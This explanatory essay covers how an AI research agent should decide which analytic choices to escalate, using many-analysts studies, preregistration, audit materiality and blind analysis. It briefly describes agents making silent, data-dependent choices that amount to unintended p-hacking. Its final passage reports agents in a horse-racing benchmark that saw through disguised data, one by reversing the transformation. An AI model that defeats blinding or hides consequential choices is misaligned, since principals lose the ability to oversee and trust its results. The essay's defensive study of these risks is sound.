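# Which methodological decisions an AI research agent should escalate to a human

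## Analytic choices and who makes them when an agent does the research

An AI research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a study to answer a research question. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, describe agents that read a dataset's documentation, write and debug the code, choose measures and statistical models, and draft the report. The person who asked for the work, the principal, usually sees only that report. The agent makes many decisions about how to do the study, and some of them can change the answer. When it escalates a decision, it stops, or sets that step aside, until a human has decided. Escalating every decision would save nobody any work, so the agent needs a way to tell which ones a human should make.

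### From question to report

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked teams of human analysts whether dark-skinned soccer players receive red cards from referees more often than light-skinned ones do. The dataset covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had encountered in their careers. Each of its 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and lists how many games they had together and how many red cards the referee gave the player. Suppose an agent receives the same file.

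The agent first has to choose the sample. Two raters judged skin tone from photos, but photos exist for only 1,586 of the players. Those without one tend to be newcomers or players just up from a lower league, so dropping them changes which players the result describes. The agent must also decide whether to exclude outliers, since one of the human teams found that five of them strongly influenced its result. To measure skin tone, it can average the two ratings, use only one, or divide the scale into "light" and "dark". The choice matters because one rater put 626 players in the lightest category and the other put 451 there. It must then pick a model and decide which other characteristics of the player (covariates) to adjust for. For inference, it must decide how to allow for the same players and referees recurring across rows, which affects how certain the result looks. Finally, it decides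 whether to report one number or several, and which of the earlier decisions to mention.

Each of these is a *choice point*, or fork, where the agent must choose between two or more options. A *defensible alternative* is an option that a competent researcher could justify for the question. A *specification* is one complete path through all the forks, such as dropping players without photos, averaging the raters' scores, fitting a logistic regression, adjusting for playing position, and clustering the errors by player. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, including the population and outcome. Here it might be the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players relative to the lightest-skinned, among first-division players in the same position. Removing the adjustment for position changes the estimand, while clustering the errors by referee instead of by player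 does not, although the two edits look equally small in the code.

### Competent analysts diverge

Twenty-nine teams, totalling 61 analysts, answered the red-card question. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. (A ratio of 1 means no difference; 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players.) Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. The range slightly overstates their disagreement, since 24 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.5 and the two highest are extremely imprecise (the 95% interval around 2.93 runs from 0.11 to 78.66). Still, someone who read only one report would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of reading that there was no significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor the ratings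 their peers gave them explained the differences in their results.

The teams discovered a problem with one consequential choice only because they could compare their analyses. A lone analyst would have had little occasion to notice it. The leader of one team noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league, as ten teams had done, might explain some of the null results. The file recorded club and league at the time of data collection, not at the time of the card, and many players had probably moved in between, so it was doubtful whether the adjustment was legitimate.

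Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and a looser hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted 89 conclusions, because some drew a separate one for each measure of immigration. The hypothesis was rejected in 54 of these, supported in 23 and judged untestable with the data in 12. The organisers then catalogued the decisions behind the teams' 1,253 models and tried to predict the results from the 107 decisions common enough to analyse. The identified design decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

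That last figure is easy to misread, because much of the unexplained variance may be ordinary sampling error rather than hidden choices. *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) points out that 90% of the standardized estimates lie within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even an estimate that small can be statistically significant. *Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) agrees that effect sizes deserve more attention, but notes that many teams had declared the hypothesis supported despite the small effects. Teams with similar estimates therefore reached different conclusions, and a principal takes away the conclusion rather than the estimate.

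Another objection, from Engzell (2023) in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, is that the teams tested several hypotheses, since they combined different measures of immigration with six areas of policy, from pensions to housing. In other words, nobody had fixed the estimand. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that the study imitates a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. An agent given a one-sentence request is in the same position.

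The most careful measurement comes from finance. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, asked 164 teams to test six hypotheses on 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future. They write the estimate of team *j* as

Xⱼ = eⱼ + εⱼ

where εⱼ is sampling error and eⱼ is the value towards which that team's method would tend with unlimited data. If every team agreed on a method, all the eⱼ would be equal. They define the *nonstandard error* as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the teams' estimates. For the first hypothesis, on whether the market had become more or less efficient, the median estimate was a decline of 1.1% a year and the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points. The typical team's standard error of 2.5% would on its own produce a spread of about 3.4 points. Papers routinely report the standard error. The disagreement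 over method, which was at least as large, does not appear in any single paper.

Much of that disagreement came from decisions that look like technical details. In an efficient market, prices move roughly like a random walk. A team has to decide how to measure that, how often to sample prices and what counts as an outlier. Teams that compared seconds with minutes tended to find a decline in efficiency, while some that compared days with months found an increase. The spread in results was smaller for hypotheses that left less to decide, such as the one on clients' share of trading volume. Several rounds of feedback, in which teams also saw the five best-rated papers, cut the spread by 47.2%. The teams mostly underestimated how much their results differed.

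Projects that give many analysts the same question may favour questions on which the organisers expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) addressed this concern by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. The reanalysts could see the published study, which may have biased them towards its answer, though some may equally have wanted to find something new. The results provide the best available rough base rate: another competent analyst fails to reach a published study's conclusion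 about one time in four.

### Why one reasonable analysis can mislead

Even when every step is sound, a single analysis has a further problem, which concerns *when* the analyst makes the choices. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures. Here y is the data, φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons, and T is the resulting test.

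1. T(y): only one test is possible.
2. T(y; φ): the analyst fixes the choices before seeing the data.
3. T(y; φ(y)): the analyst looks at the data, makes the choices that seem sensible in their light, and runs one test.
4. T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. This is what people usually mean by fishing or p-hacking.

Their claim is that honest researchers mostly follow the third procedure while believing that they follow the second.

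Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can be a problem even if the analyst runs only one test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and that probability depends on what the analyst would have done had the data been different. Gelman and Loken imagine a study testing whether context affects how Democrats and Republicans perform on mathematics problems about either health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researchers can explain it by saying that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, they can say that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis will seem natural once the data are in. With two independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a significant pattern by luck is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With ten subgroups, it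 is about 40%. The problem matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy, while findings of large effects in large samples mostly hold up.

Researchers therefore distinguish exploratory from confirmatory analysis. In *exploratory analysis*, the data shape the choices, as when an analyst compares red cards by league, position and referee's country to see where a gap turns up. *Confirmatory analysis* tests a prediction with the choices already fixed, as when the analyst finds a gap in one league and then tests for it in the next season's matches. *Preregistration* is a dated record of the plan, made before the analysis. For example, the analyst might file "logistic regression, adjusting for position, all players with photos" with a registry before opening the data. A related safeguard in machine learning is the *held-out test set*, data used only for the final evaluation. A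 developer building a model to predict red cards might set aside 400 players and score the finished model on them once.

An agent that runs code, reads the output and revises the code follows the third procedure by default, and it can reach a significant result without looking for one.

### What changes when an agent chooses

Researchers left analytic choices unreported before AI. Gao and Xiao reassessed ten published studies from a management journal and found that the articles mostly did not mention the choices with the most power to overturn a conclusion. Using an agent changes how many such choices there are and who knows about them.

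Menkveld and colleagues estimate that their project took about 27 person-years of labour. Gao and Xiao ran a similar design with 150 autonomous coding agents and six hypotheses in about 25 hours for $1,558, or roughly ten dollars an agent. At that speed, a principal may receive more finished analyses in a day than anyone could check line by line. The agents also disagreed with one another, so delegation does not produce a single correct analytic path.

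An agent can also repeat an analysis with almost no effort. A person has to spend time on each further specification, which puts some limit on fishing for results. An agent can end up following the fourth procedure within minutes, without anyone intending it, for instance by rerunning an analysis until the output looks like a finding. But the same speed lets it run all the defensible alternatives and show every result, which few human teams could manage.

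A researcher who drops the players without photos knows that she did so, even if her paper omits it, and a colleague can ask her about it. When an agent drops them, the only trace may be a line in a script that the principal never opens. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls a choice that appears in the code but not in the write-up a *silent decision*. Complete disclosure is not a realistic solution. Breznau and colleagues observed that many analytic decisions are so small that they "often do not even register as decisions", and a report that listed hundreds of them would make the few that matter hard to find.

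### Four responses to a choice point

At a choice point that it has noticed, an agent can do one of four things.

1. *Proceed.* The agent takes an option and moves on, and only the code shows what it did. This suits choices that cannot touch the result, such as which number stands for which league in the data file.
2. *Proceed and record.* The agent takes an option and states in the report what it chose, what else was open and why. In the red-card project, the teams with logistic models had a median odds ratio of 1.34 and those with Poisson models 1.36. Either will probably do, but a reader should be able to see which one the agent used.
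3. *Run the alternatives and report them.* The doubtful adjustment for club and league is a good candidate. A second run without it shows whether it matters, at the price of some computing time and a longer report.
4. *Stop and ask.* Some options answer different questions, and then no amount of computing can settle which is right. Twenty of the 29 teams adjusted for playing position. Without the adjustment, the estimate compares dark-skinned players with light-skinned players overall; with it, the comparison is between players in the same position. Only the principal knows which of these they wanted. The price is an *interruption cost*: the human time, lost concentration and delay that one question causes.

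The responses can be combined, but their order matters. An agent could first run the analysis with and without position, then ask only if the results differ, which would spare the principal many pointless questions. But a principal who sees both results before deciding is following the third procedure again, choosing φ in light of y. Balaji and colleagues designed their viewer with this in mind, so a reviewer can see where analyses diverge but not how a given option would change the outcome. An agent can likewise tell the principal that the two versions disagree and withhold the direction of each result until the principal has answered.

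## Writing down in advance what the agent may decide

A principal can answer many of an agent's questions before the agent opens the data. If the brief for the red-card study includes the line "compare players in the same position", the agent has no reason to stop and ask which players to compare. Answering early also prevents the results from influencing the answer.

The agent will fill in whatever the principal leaves out. In *With Great Powers*, a practical guide to agents for social scientists, Paci warns that a prompt without a method leaves that choice to the model, whose tendencies the researcher cannot easily check. If the principal doesn't state the outcome or metric, the agent has to guess that too.

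### What to fix and what to delegate

In a study that tests a claim, the principal needs to fix the question, the estimand, the primary outcome (the one that determines the conclusion if several outcomes conflict), the exclusion rules, the method and the stopping rule. If the job is to build a predictive model, a success metric replaces the primary outcome. For the red-card model, that metric might be the share of the 400 held-out players' red cards that the model predicts.

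A stopping rule normally sets the sample size so that researchers cannot keep collecting data until the result is significant. An agent with a finished dataset can still keep trying models until one gives a significant result, so its stopping rule should cap the number of analyses or specify the primary one.

The principal also has to decide which results would count as a yes, a no or a don't know. Plans often omit this, according to Lakens's textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*. Its worked example tests the prediction that films with Brad Pitt and films with Edward Norton are equally good. The plan compares the average online ratings of Pitt's 62 films and Norton's 39, and treats any gap under half a point on a ten-point scale as too small to matter. The prediction holds if the data rule out a gap of half a point or more, fails if they show a gap different from zero, and stays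 open if they do neither. Lakens accepts a 15% error rate for both tests because the two actors will not make enough new films for years. The chapter recommends writing such a plan as code and running it on simulated data, which exposes any step the plan has left vague. An agent can draft that script in minutes for the principal to approve.

Fixing the primary outcome in advance may matter a good deal. Lakens cites Kaplan and Irvin's comparison of trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before registration of the primary outcome became compulsory, 17 of 30 trials found a significant effect, and afterwards 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

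For everything else, Paci separates procedural tasks, which follow a checklist and have a verifiable target, from substantive ones, which depend on knowledge particular to the project. To find the substantive ones, Paci suggests that the agent interview the researcher before it starts. In an example about designing a survey on AI adoption, the agent asked eight questions, including who the respondents were and what to cut if the questionnaire ran too long. It asked a question only if a wrong answer would damage the survey's validity and the researcher would know better than the model. The agent could word standard demographic items itself. Paci still advises giving the agent substantial instructions at the start, because it can only ask about what it recognises as important.

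*Decision rights* are the written answer to who decides what. *The AutoResearch Moment* (2026), a position paper, proposes something similar for automated research, with an objective sheet, programme boundaries and a role map. For the red-card study, a short table would do (the 20% threshold is only an illustration):

| Choice | Who decides | Instruction in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for playing position | Principal, before the run | Adjust; the estimand compares players in the same position |
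| Combining the two skin-tone ratings | Principal, before the run | Average them |
| Players without a photo | Agent, under a rule | Exclude them, but ask first if they exceed 20% of players |
| Adjusting for club and league | Agent, running both versions | Leave it out of the main result and report the other version beside it |
| Logistic or Poisson model | Agent | Pick one and record it |
| Numbering of leagues, layout of charts | Agent | No record needed |
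| Any other change to whom or what the result describes | Principal, during the run | Stop and ask |

With the real file, the photo rule would lead to a question, since 467 of the 2,053 players, or 23%, have no photo.

### Rules for what the data might show

The photo rule has the form "if the data show X, do Y". The analysis still depends on the data, but everyone knows beforehand how. The agent can run the entire procedure, including the rule, on simulated data with no effect and count how often it produces a false positive, which nobody could do if an analyst improvised the decision.

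Writing new rules for every study takes time, and some problems only come up after data collection starts. Lin and Green (2016), in *Standard Operating Procedures*, therefore proposed a standing document of defaults for whatever a study's plan leaves out. Green Lab, Green's research group at Columbia University, keeps one for its randomized experiments. A study's own plan always overrides it. The defaults even specify the seed for the random number generator, which is always 1234567.

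Under one default, the lab replaces a covariate's missing values with the overall average if no more than 10% are missing. Above 10%, it fills the gaps with a constant and adds a variable that marks which values were missing. An agent could apply this rule without help, but it should not carry it over to the red-card data. Covariates mainly make the estimate more precise in a randomized experiment, but in observational data they have to remove real differences between the groups, and crude filling-in can leave some of those differences in place.

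Green Lab's default for attrition (missing outcomes for some subjects) includes a step that needs a person. The lab checks whether staff treated the groups alike, whether the groups lost subjects at different rates, and whether they lost different kinds of subjects. If a check fails and the plan has no remedy, the lab tries again to reach a sample of the missing subjects. Where that is impractical, it asks a disinterested "jury" of colleagues whether the treatment plausibly pushed people in only one direction, towards dropping out or towards staying. If so, the lab reports a narrower range for the effect, and otherwise a wider one. In both cases it also reports the originally planned analysis.

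The lab also consults a "blind jury" when a new source of background data turns up after the experiment has begun. The jurors say which covariates they would have included if the source had existed when the lab registered its plan, and they see nothing that hints at how a covariate would change the result. An agent can likewise ask its principal to make a decision without revealing how each option would affect the result.

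Plan templates can include fields for such rules. *Pre-analysis Plan Outline*, for example, has fields for the thresholds at which to drop an outcome that barely varies or has too many missing values. An agent's standing defaults fit naturally in what Paci calls a skill, a reusable text file with the researcher's preferred method for a recurring task.

### When neither the brief nor the defaults cover a choice

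The agent then falls back on the behaviour its developer has trained into it. OpenAI describes the behaviour it intends in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision compares an agent to a consultant working under a scope of work. The agent may act only within explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI expects the agent to fill in missing details itself within that scope, while controlling side effects in the world. The October 2025 text of the *Model Spec* (2025) adds that the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's list of changes for the latest revision, from August 2026, does not mention this rule.

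These rules fit some research decisions better than others. The guidance to prefer reversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises helps when the agent is about to overwrite the raw data. It helps less when the agent is about to drop a covariate, which is reversible and affects nothing outside the analysis but can change the estimand. The advice about the user's intent is more relevant, but "as appropriate" leaves the agent to decide whether to ask about, for example, the adjustment for playing position. A principal who gives no instructions about such decisions should probably expect the agent to proceed without asking.

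The principal can change this with an instruction such as "ask before changing the sample", which should take precedence because OpenAI treats most of its guidance as defaults that users may override. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

### Amending the plan and departing from it

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Suggested Guidelines for Rigorous, Reproducible Research* says that randomized clinical trials require a pre-specified statistical analysis plan, and suggests that a plan may matter even more in observational research, where no single analysis is the obvious choice. *Update your preregistration*, guidance for users of the PsychArchives repository, lets researchers change their plan before they have access to the data by filing a new version with its own date, while the old version stays on record. Once they have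 access, they report what they did differently instead.

An agent may open the data in the first seconds of a run, leaving almost no time to amend the plan. The principal can extend that time by first giving the agent the data without the real outcomes. Green Lab does this to find regressions that will not run. It tries the planned model on mock outcomes, drops covariates until the model works, and only then looks at the real outcomes.

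Human researchers rarely carry out a plan exactly. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that 25 had departed from their plans. Only one study disclosed all its departures. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four manuscripts (28%) either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure.

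Some of these departures were surely right. Claesen and colleagues call it bad statistical judgement to follow a deficient plan to the letter, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that strict adherence can lock researchers into invalid inferences. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, judges departures by two standards. *Severity* is how well a test can prove a prediction wrong when it is wrong and right when it is right. *Validity* is how close the inference comes to the truth. Suppose the red-card plan had included the adjustment for club and league, and the agent then discovered that the file lists players' later clubs. Dropping the adjustment would make the conclusion more valid. If the agent had already seen the results, dropping it would also make the test less severe, because the results might have influenced the decision.

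Rubin (2025) objects that departures from the planned analysis made in response to the sample raise the false-positive rate by an unknown amount. That seems correct, and it is compatible with Lakens's point, because an estimate can move closer to the truth while its p-value loses its usual meaning. It is sensible to report the planned analysis next to the revised one whenever the planned one can still be run.

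Agents also need to distinguish correcting an error from changing the test. A correction makes the analysis do what the principal already intended. For example, if the agent's script read "99", which marks a missing value in the file, as a skin-tone rating, fixing this doesn't change the question or the criterion for success. A change of test alters which results would count as support. Lakens describes researchers who get p = 0.08 from a two-sided test and then decide that a one-sided test was justified all along, which gives p = 0.04. Doing this routinely raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. The agent can make a correction and record it, but it should take a change of test to the principal.

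Even corrections can bias a result if the agent looks for bugs only when the result is disappointing. Green Lab allows outliers to prompt a check of the data, as long as the people checking do not know the results and handle both groups the same way. The same safeguard would work for corrections.

Willroth and Atherton (2024) sort departures from the plan by how necessary they are. Some are unavoidable, such as when nobody collected a planned variable. Others clearly improve the study, such as changing the model when the data violate one of its assumptions. When the alternative is only a matter of preference, they would keep the planned analysis as the main one and report the other as a supplement. They advise against arbitrary changes, such as a new significance threshold.

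Their reporting table has a row for each departure from the plan, with its type, the reason, the timing, the original wording, what the researchers did instead, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part lists "unregistered steps", meaning decisions the plan left open. In one of their own studies, they departed from the plan by not dividing age by ten, which changed only the units of the coefficients. In another, the plan did not specify whether to treat rurality as a set of categories or as a continuous scale. They chose categories after seeing results, so they reported both versions.

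Authors have little reason to hide such changes. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 psychology editors (of 170 invited) how a departure would affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (significantly negative) to 5 (significantly positive). Disclosed departures averaged 3.3 and undisclosed ones 1.3. *Psychological Science* now requires authors to state any departures and encourages them to use the table, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. An agent can fill in each row when it makes the change, while the reason and the timing are still in its log.

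### How much a brief can hold

Adding to the brief after every unforeseen choice works only up to a point, because a model can take only so much text into account at once (its context window). Paci warns that as the window fills up, the model follows earlier instructions less reliably and drops constraints. Paci draws on practical experience and gives no measurements, so it is hard to know how long a brief can safely be. Paci suggests keeping the plan in a file, dividing the work into stages with their own shorter plans, and starting each stage in a fresh session that loads only what it needs.

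No brief can be long enough to cover every decision. OpenAI compares its own rules to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the ones it missed. A principal who settled all 107 decisions from the immigration study beforehand would also have done much of the agent's work. A brief should focus on the choices that could change the conclusion or what it means.

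## Judging whether a choice is material

A choice is *material* if a defensible alternative could change the conclusion or what it means. An agent can often detect a changed conclusion by running the alternatives and comparing the numbers. A changed meaning is harder to detect because the numbers may barely change.

Consider an invented trial with made-up numbers. A charity picks 20 of 40 schools at random and offers their pupils tutoring. At the end of the year each of the 40 schools gives a reading test to 40 pupils, 1,600 in total, but 120 of them miss it. The agent leaves those pupils out, adjusts for last year's marks, and treats the pupils as independent of one another. It estimates that tutoring raised reading scores by 0.12 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. It then considers four changes:

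- fill in (impute) the 120 missing scores, using what the file contains about those pupils
- cluster the standard errors by school, to allow for pupils in the same school having similar scores
- rescale a covariate, by converting last year's marks to percentile ranks
- use the maths test instead of the reading test

### Numerical tests

The simplest test is whether an alternative reverses the sign of the effect or the study's conclusion. Suppose the programme's success is defined in the brief as a positive effect that is significant at the 5% level. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives z, and a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

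| Analysis | Estimate | Standard error | z | p | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.016 | |
| Impute the missing scores | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0.072 | 0.6 |
| Cluster by school | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Percentile ranks | 0.118 | 0.05 | 2.36 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| Maths instead of reading | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.00006 | 1.6 |

None of the changes reverses the sign. Imputing the scores and clustering by school each turn a yes into a don't know.

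The verdict alone is a crude signal. A move from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 counts as a reversal although almost nothing has changed, while the large jump from reading to maths does not count. The agent should therefore also measure how far the estimate moves in standard errors, as in the last column. The acceptable movement depends on how close the result is to the threshold. Here z starts 0.44 above 1.96, so a drop of more than 0.44 standard errors loses significance, and a quarter of a standard error would be a reasonable cut-off. The principal may prefer a cut-off with a practical meaning. If the charity needs an effect of at least 0.10 to justify the cost, the fall from 0.12 to 0.09 matters whatever the standard error.

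These tests change one thing at a time. Gao and Xiao use a measure that covers combinations of choices. They take all the valid specifications and calculate the *survival rate*, the share in which the effect has the published sign and p is below 0.05. A fork's *invalidation rate* is the spread in survival across its options:

invalidation rate = highest survival rate − lowest survival rate

In one published study, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. That fork has an invalidation rate of 56 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on which definition is used.

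In the tutoring trial, the missing-scores and covariate forks give four specifications. If the two shifts add up, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.118 without imputation, and 0.09 and 0.088 with it. At a standard error of 0.05, only the estimates without imputation are significant. The missing-scores fork therefore has an invalidation rate of 100 points, and the covariate fork has a rate of zero.

Gao and Xiao note that the measure counts each near-duplicate specification in full and leaves out any that no agent proposed. It also drops to zero when no specification survives. With clustering by school, none of the four specifications is significant, so both forks score zero even though imputing still cuts the estimate by a quarter. The agent should therefore report the survival rate alongside the measure. Balaji and colleagues instead call a fork pivotal if many analyses reach it and split over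 it, which an agent can count without looking at any result.

The agent should settle the standard errors first, because so much depends on them. The right choice here is to cluster them by school. The charity assigned tutoring by school, so treating pupils as independent overstates the evidence. With 40 pupils per school, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 39ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores of pupils in the same school. A ρ of only 0.025 raises it from 0.05 to 0.07. Gao and Xiao's system fixes the method of inference before it produces any estimate, and in one study clustering at the level of assignment raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15.

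Once the standard error is 0.07, imputing the scores raises p from 0.087 to 0.20, which no longer changes the verdict. Switching to maths lowers p from 0.087 to 0.004, which now changes it. Whether one choice is material can depend on the others, so the agent has to repeat the tests when an important choice changes.

### Tests that no number settles

Switching from reading to maths changes the research question. If the maths estimate had also been 0.12, with the same standard error, no numerical test would have shown a difference, but the charity would still have learned nothing about reading. The agent should take such a change to the principal regardless of the results.

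Whether a choice is material also depends on when the agent makes it. Once the agent knows that p is 0.087, even the percentile ranks are no longer a routine choice, because it might keep whichever version helps. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that reviewers can judge whether a reported analysis is valid, but often cannot tell whether someone picked it from many because it supported a preferred conclusion. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls this problem "invisible forking" and notes that work with an AI assistant leaves no audit trail unless the analyst builds one. The agent's log should show when it first saw a result, and the principal should decide any later choice that isn't a plain correction.

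Other choices rest on a value judgement that the data can't settle. The right significance threshold for the tutoring trial depends on whether a false positive or a false negative would be worse. A false positive would do little harm if the charity can easily cancel the programme next year, but much more if the charity would have to close a breakfast club to pay for the tutoring.

The principal may also know facts that are not in the file. In a composite case of Ashton's, a state education agency evaluates a reading programme that 30 districts adopted in 2023 and finds a significant improvement in scores. The state also introduced a different reading test that year, and the improvement reflects the new test. An agent that did not know this could run hundreds of specifications, find the improvement in all of them and conclude that the result was robust. In another of Ashton's cases, a pay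 audit after a merger matches employees by job title, although a "Senior Analyst" in one company does the work of a "Manager" in the other. The usual diagnostics show no problem because they compare only the titles.

The 120 missing scores raise the same problem. Leaving them out is probably harmless if those pupils were on a school trip. But if some schools kept weak readers at home on the day of the test, omitting their scores could bias the result, and imputing them from last year's marks might not fully correct the bias. A head teacher could probably say which happened.

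Finally, some steps cannot be undone, such as overwriting the only copy of the raw scores or sending a preliminary result to the schools. Anyone who has looked at the outcome also cannot go back to making choices without knowing it.

With both kinds of test, the four choices come out as follows.

| Choice | Classification | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Impute the missing scores | Material: it moves the estimate by 0.03, and the right method depends on why pupils were absent | Ask why they were absent, and report both versions |
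| Cluster by school | Settled by the design: ignoring schools is not a defensible alternative | Cluster, and state prominently that the result is not significant |
| Percentile ranks | Immaterial, if the agent chooses before seeing results | Pick one and record it |
| Maths instead of reading | Material: it changes the question | Stop and ask |

### How auditors judge materiality

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since they can't pursue every small error in a company's accounts. A common rule of thumb treats an error of less than 5% as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rejects relying on this rule alone. It discusses a company that overstated its net income by 4%, whose managers argued that this was acceptable because no single item was off by more than 5%. The staff accept a percentage only as a first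 step, and call an item material if it would very likely matter to a reasonable person relying on the accounts. A small error can meet that standard if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend or helps managers earn a bonus. According to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024), experts thought the bulletin had held up well after 25 years.

The international standard for auditors, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), also treats a percentage as a starting point. Its examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a non-profit. Auditors then set a lower working threshold, called *performance materiality*, because small errors may add up to a large one and some will escape detection. The British regulator's version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), calls this danger *aggregation risk*. Both standards require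 auditors to revise the threshold if they learn something that would have led them to set a different one. Both also accept that auditors cannot practicably design procedures to find every error that is material because of its nature rather than its size. An agent has the same problem, since running more specifications will not reveal that a state changed its reading test.

The comparison with auditing is inexact in several ways. An auditor measures an error against what the accounting rules require, but neither 0.12 nor 0.09 is an error if both analyses are defensible. The measure used to judge materiality can also change, as when clustering raised the standard error from 0.05 to 0.07. The agent's task is easier in one respect, because auditors have to consider the common needs of investors as a group, while an agent usually has one principal, who can tell it what size of effect would matter.

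The most serious difference from accounting is that an agent sees a result when it measures how much an alternative moves the estimate, and that result may influence which option it picks. By contrast, measuring an accounting error does not make the company's profit figure less reliable.

### Checking materiality without seeing the result

Particle physicists deal with this through *blind analysis*, making every analytic decision before anyone sees the real result. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued for using it more widely in science. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, blinding a language model wherever you would blind a human analyst.

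*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to prepare blinded data, each suited to different checks.

- *Shuffle the values in every column.* The agent can see how many scores are missing and how each variable is distributed. It cannot see relationships, such as whether pupils with low marks last year were more likely to miss the test.
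- *Leave out the outcome.* The agent can now study those relationships and check whether tutored schools had more absences. It cannot spot problems in the reading scores themselves, such as many pupils getting full marks. Some information may also leak, because last year's marks predict this year's.
- *Keep everything real except the outcome, and shuffle that.* This *placeholder outcome* has the same distribution as the real one but no real connection to tutoring.

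In a trial like this one, it is better to shuffle tutoring labels between schools than reading scores between pupils, because moving scores at random would break up the similarity within schools and make clustering look unnecessary. The agent can hide which schools had tutoring, keep each school's pupils together, and label 20 random schools as "tutored", so that any effect in the relabelled data is due to chance. Over thousands of relabellings, the analysis that ignores schools would give a significant result about 16% of the time instead of 5%. The agent could therefore discover that it needs to cluster without learning anything about the real effect. The same runs would show how much using percentile ranks typically changes an estimate.

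Relabelling is less useful for the missing scores because it also breaks any link between tutoring and absence, which is the main reason to worry about missing scores. The agent can instead use the file without the reading scores to count absences in tutored and untutored schools. A large imbalance would be a reason to ask the principal before anyone calculates an effect.

Agents have already worked under a full protocol of this kind in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026). They developed each analysis on *Asimov data*, simulated placeholder data that match theoretical predictions, and added artificial signals to check that the analysis could recover them. They then ran it on a random 10% of the real data to look for faults and completed a seven-point checklist. The system stopped until a human approved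 the full analysis. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) uses hidden truths and artificial signals in a similar way to grade agents' physics analyses.

The agent could apply both steps to the tutoring trial. It could add 0.12 to the scores in the relabelled schools and see which options recover that effect. It could also look at four schools, which make up 10% of the real data. The standard error would be about 0.22, so the agent could find faulty code but would learn little about an effect of 0.12.

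Some questions still need the real outcome, such as how far imputing the scores moves the estimate. A separate program can hold the reading scores, run both versions and report only whether the gap exceeds the cut-off. Even that answer reveals something about the result. If the program also reports that the verdict changes, the agent learns that one of the versions is significant. An agent could infer much of the result by submitting many such queries, so the program should limit and log them.

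Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, a data manager who hides the results and an analyst who designs the analysis. An agent that can open the original file is not blind, even if its instructions tell it not to look. Disguising the data is also a weak safeguard. *JockeyBench* (2026), which tested agents on horse-racing data, replaced field names with meaningless codes and transformed the numbers. Claude Opus 5 still recognised the horses' past finishing positions, because they form a complete ranking within each race, and GPT-6-Astra worked out how to reverse the transformation.

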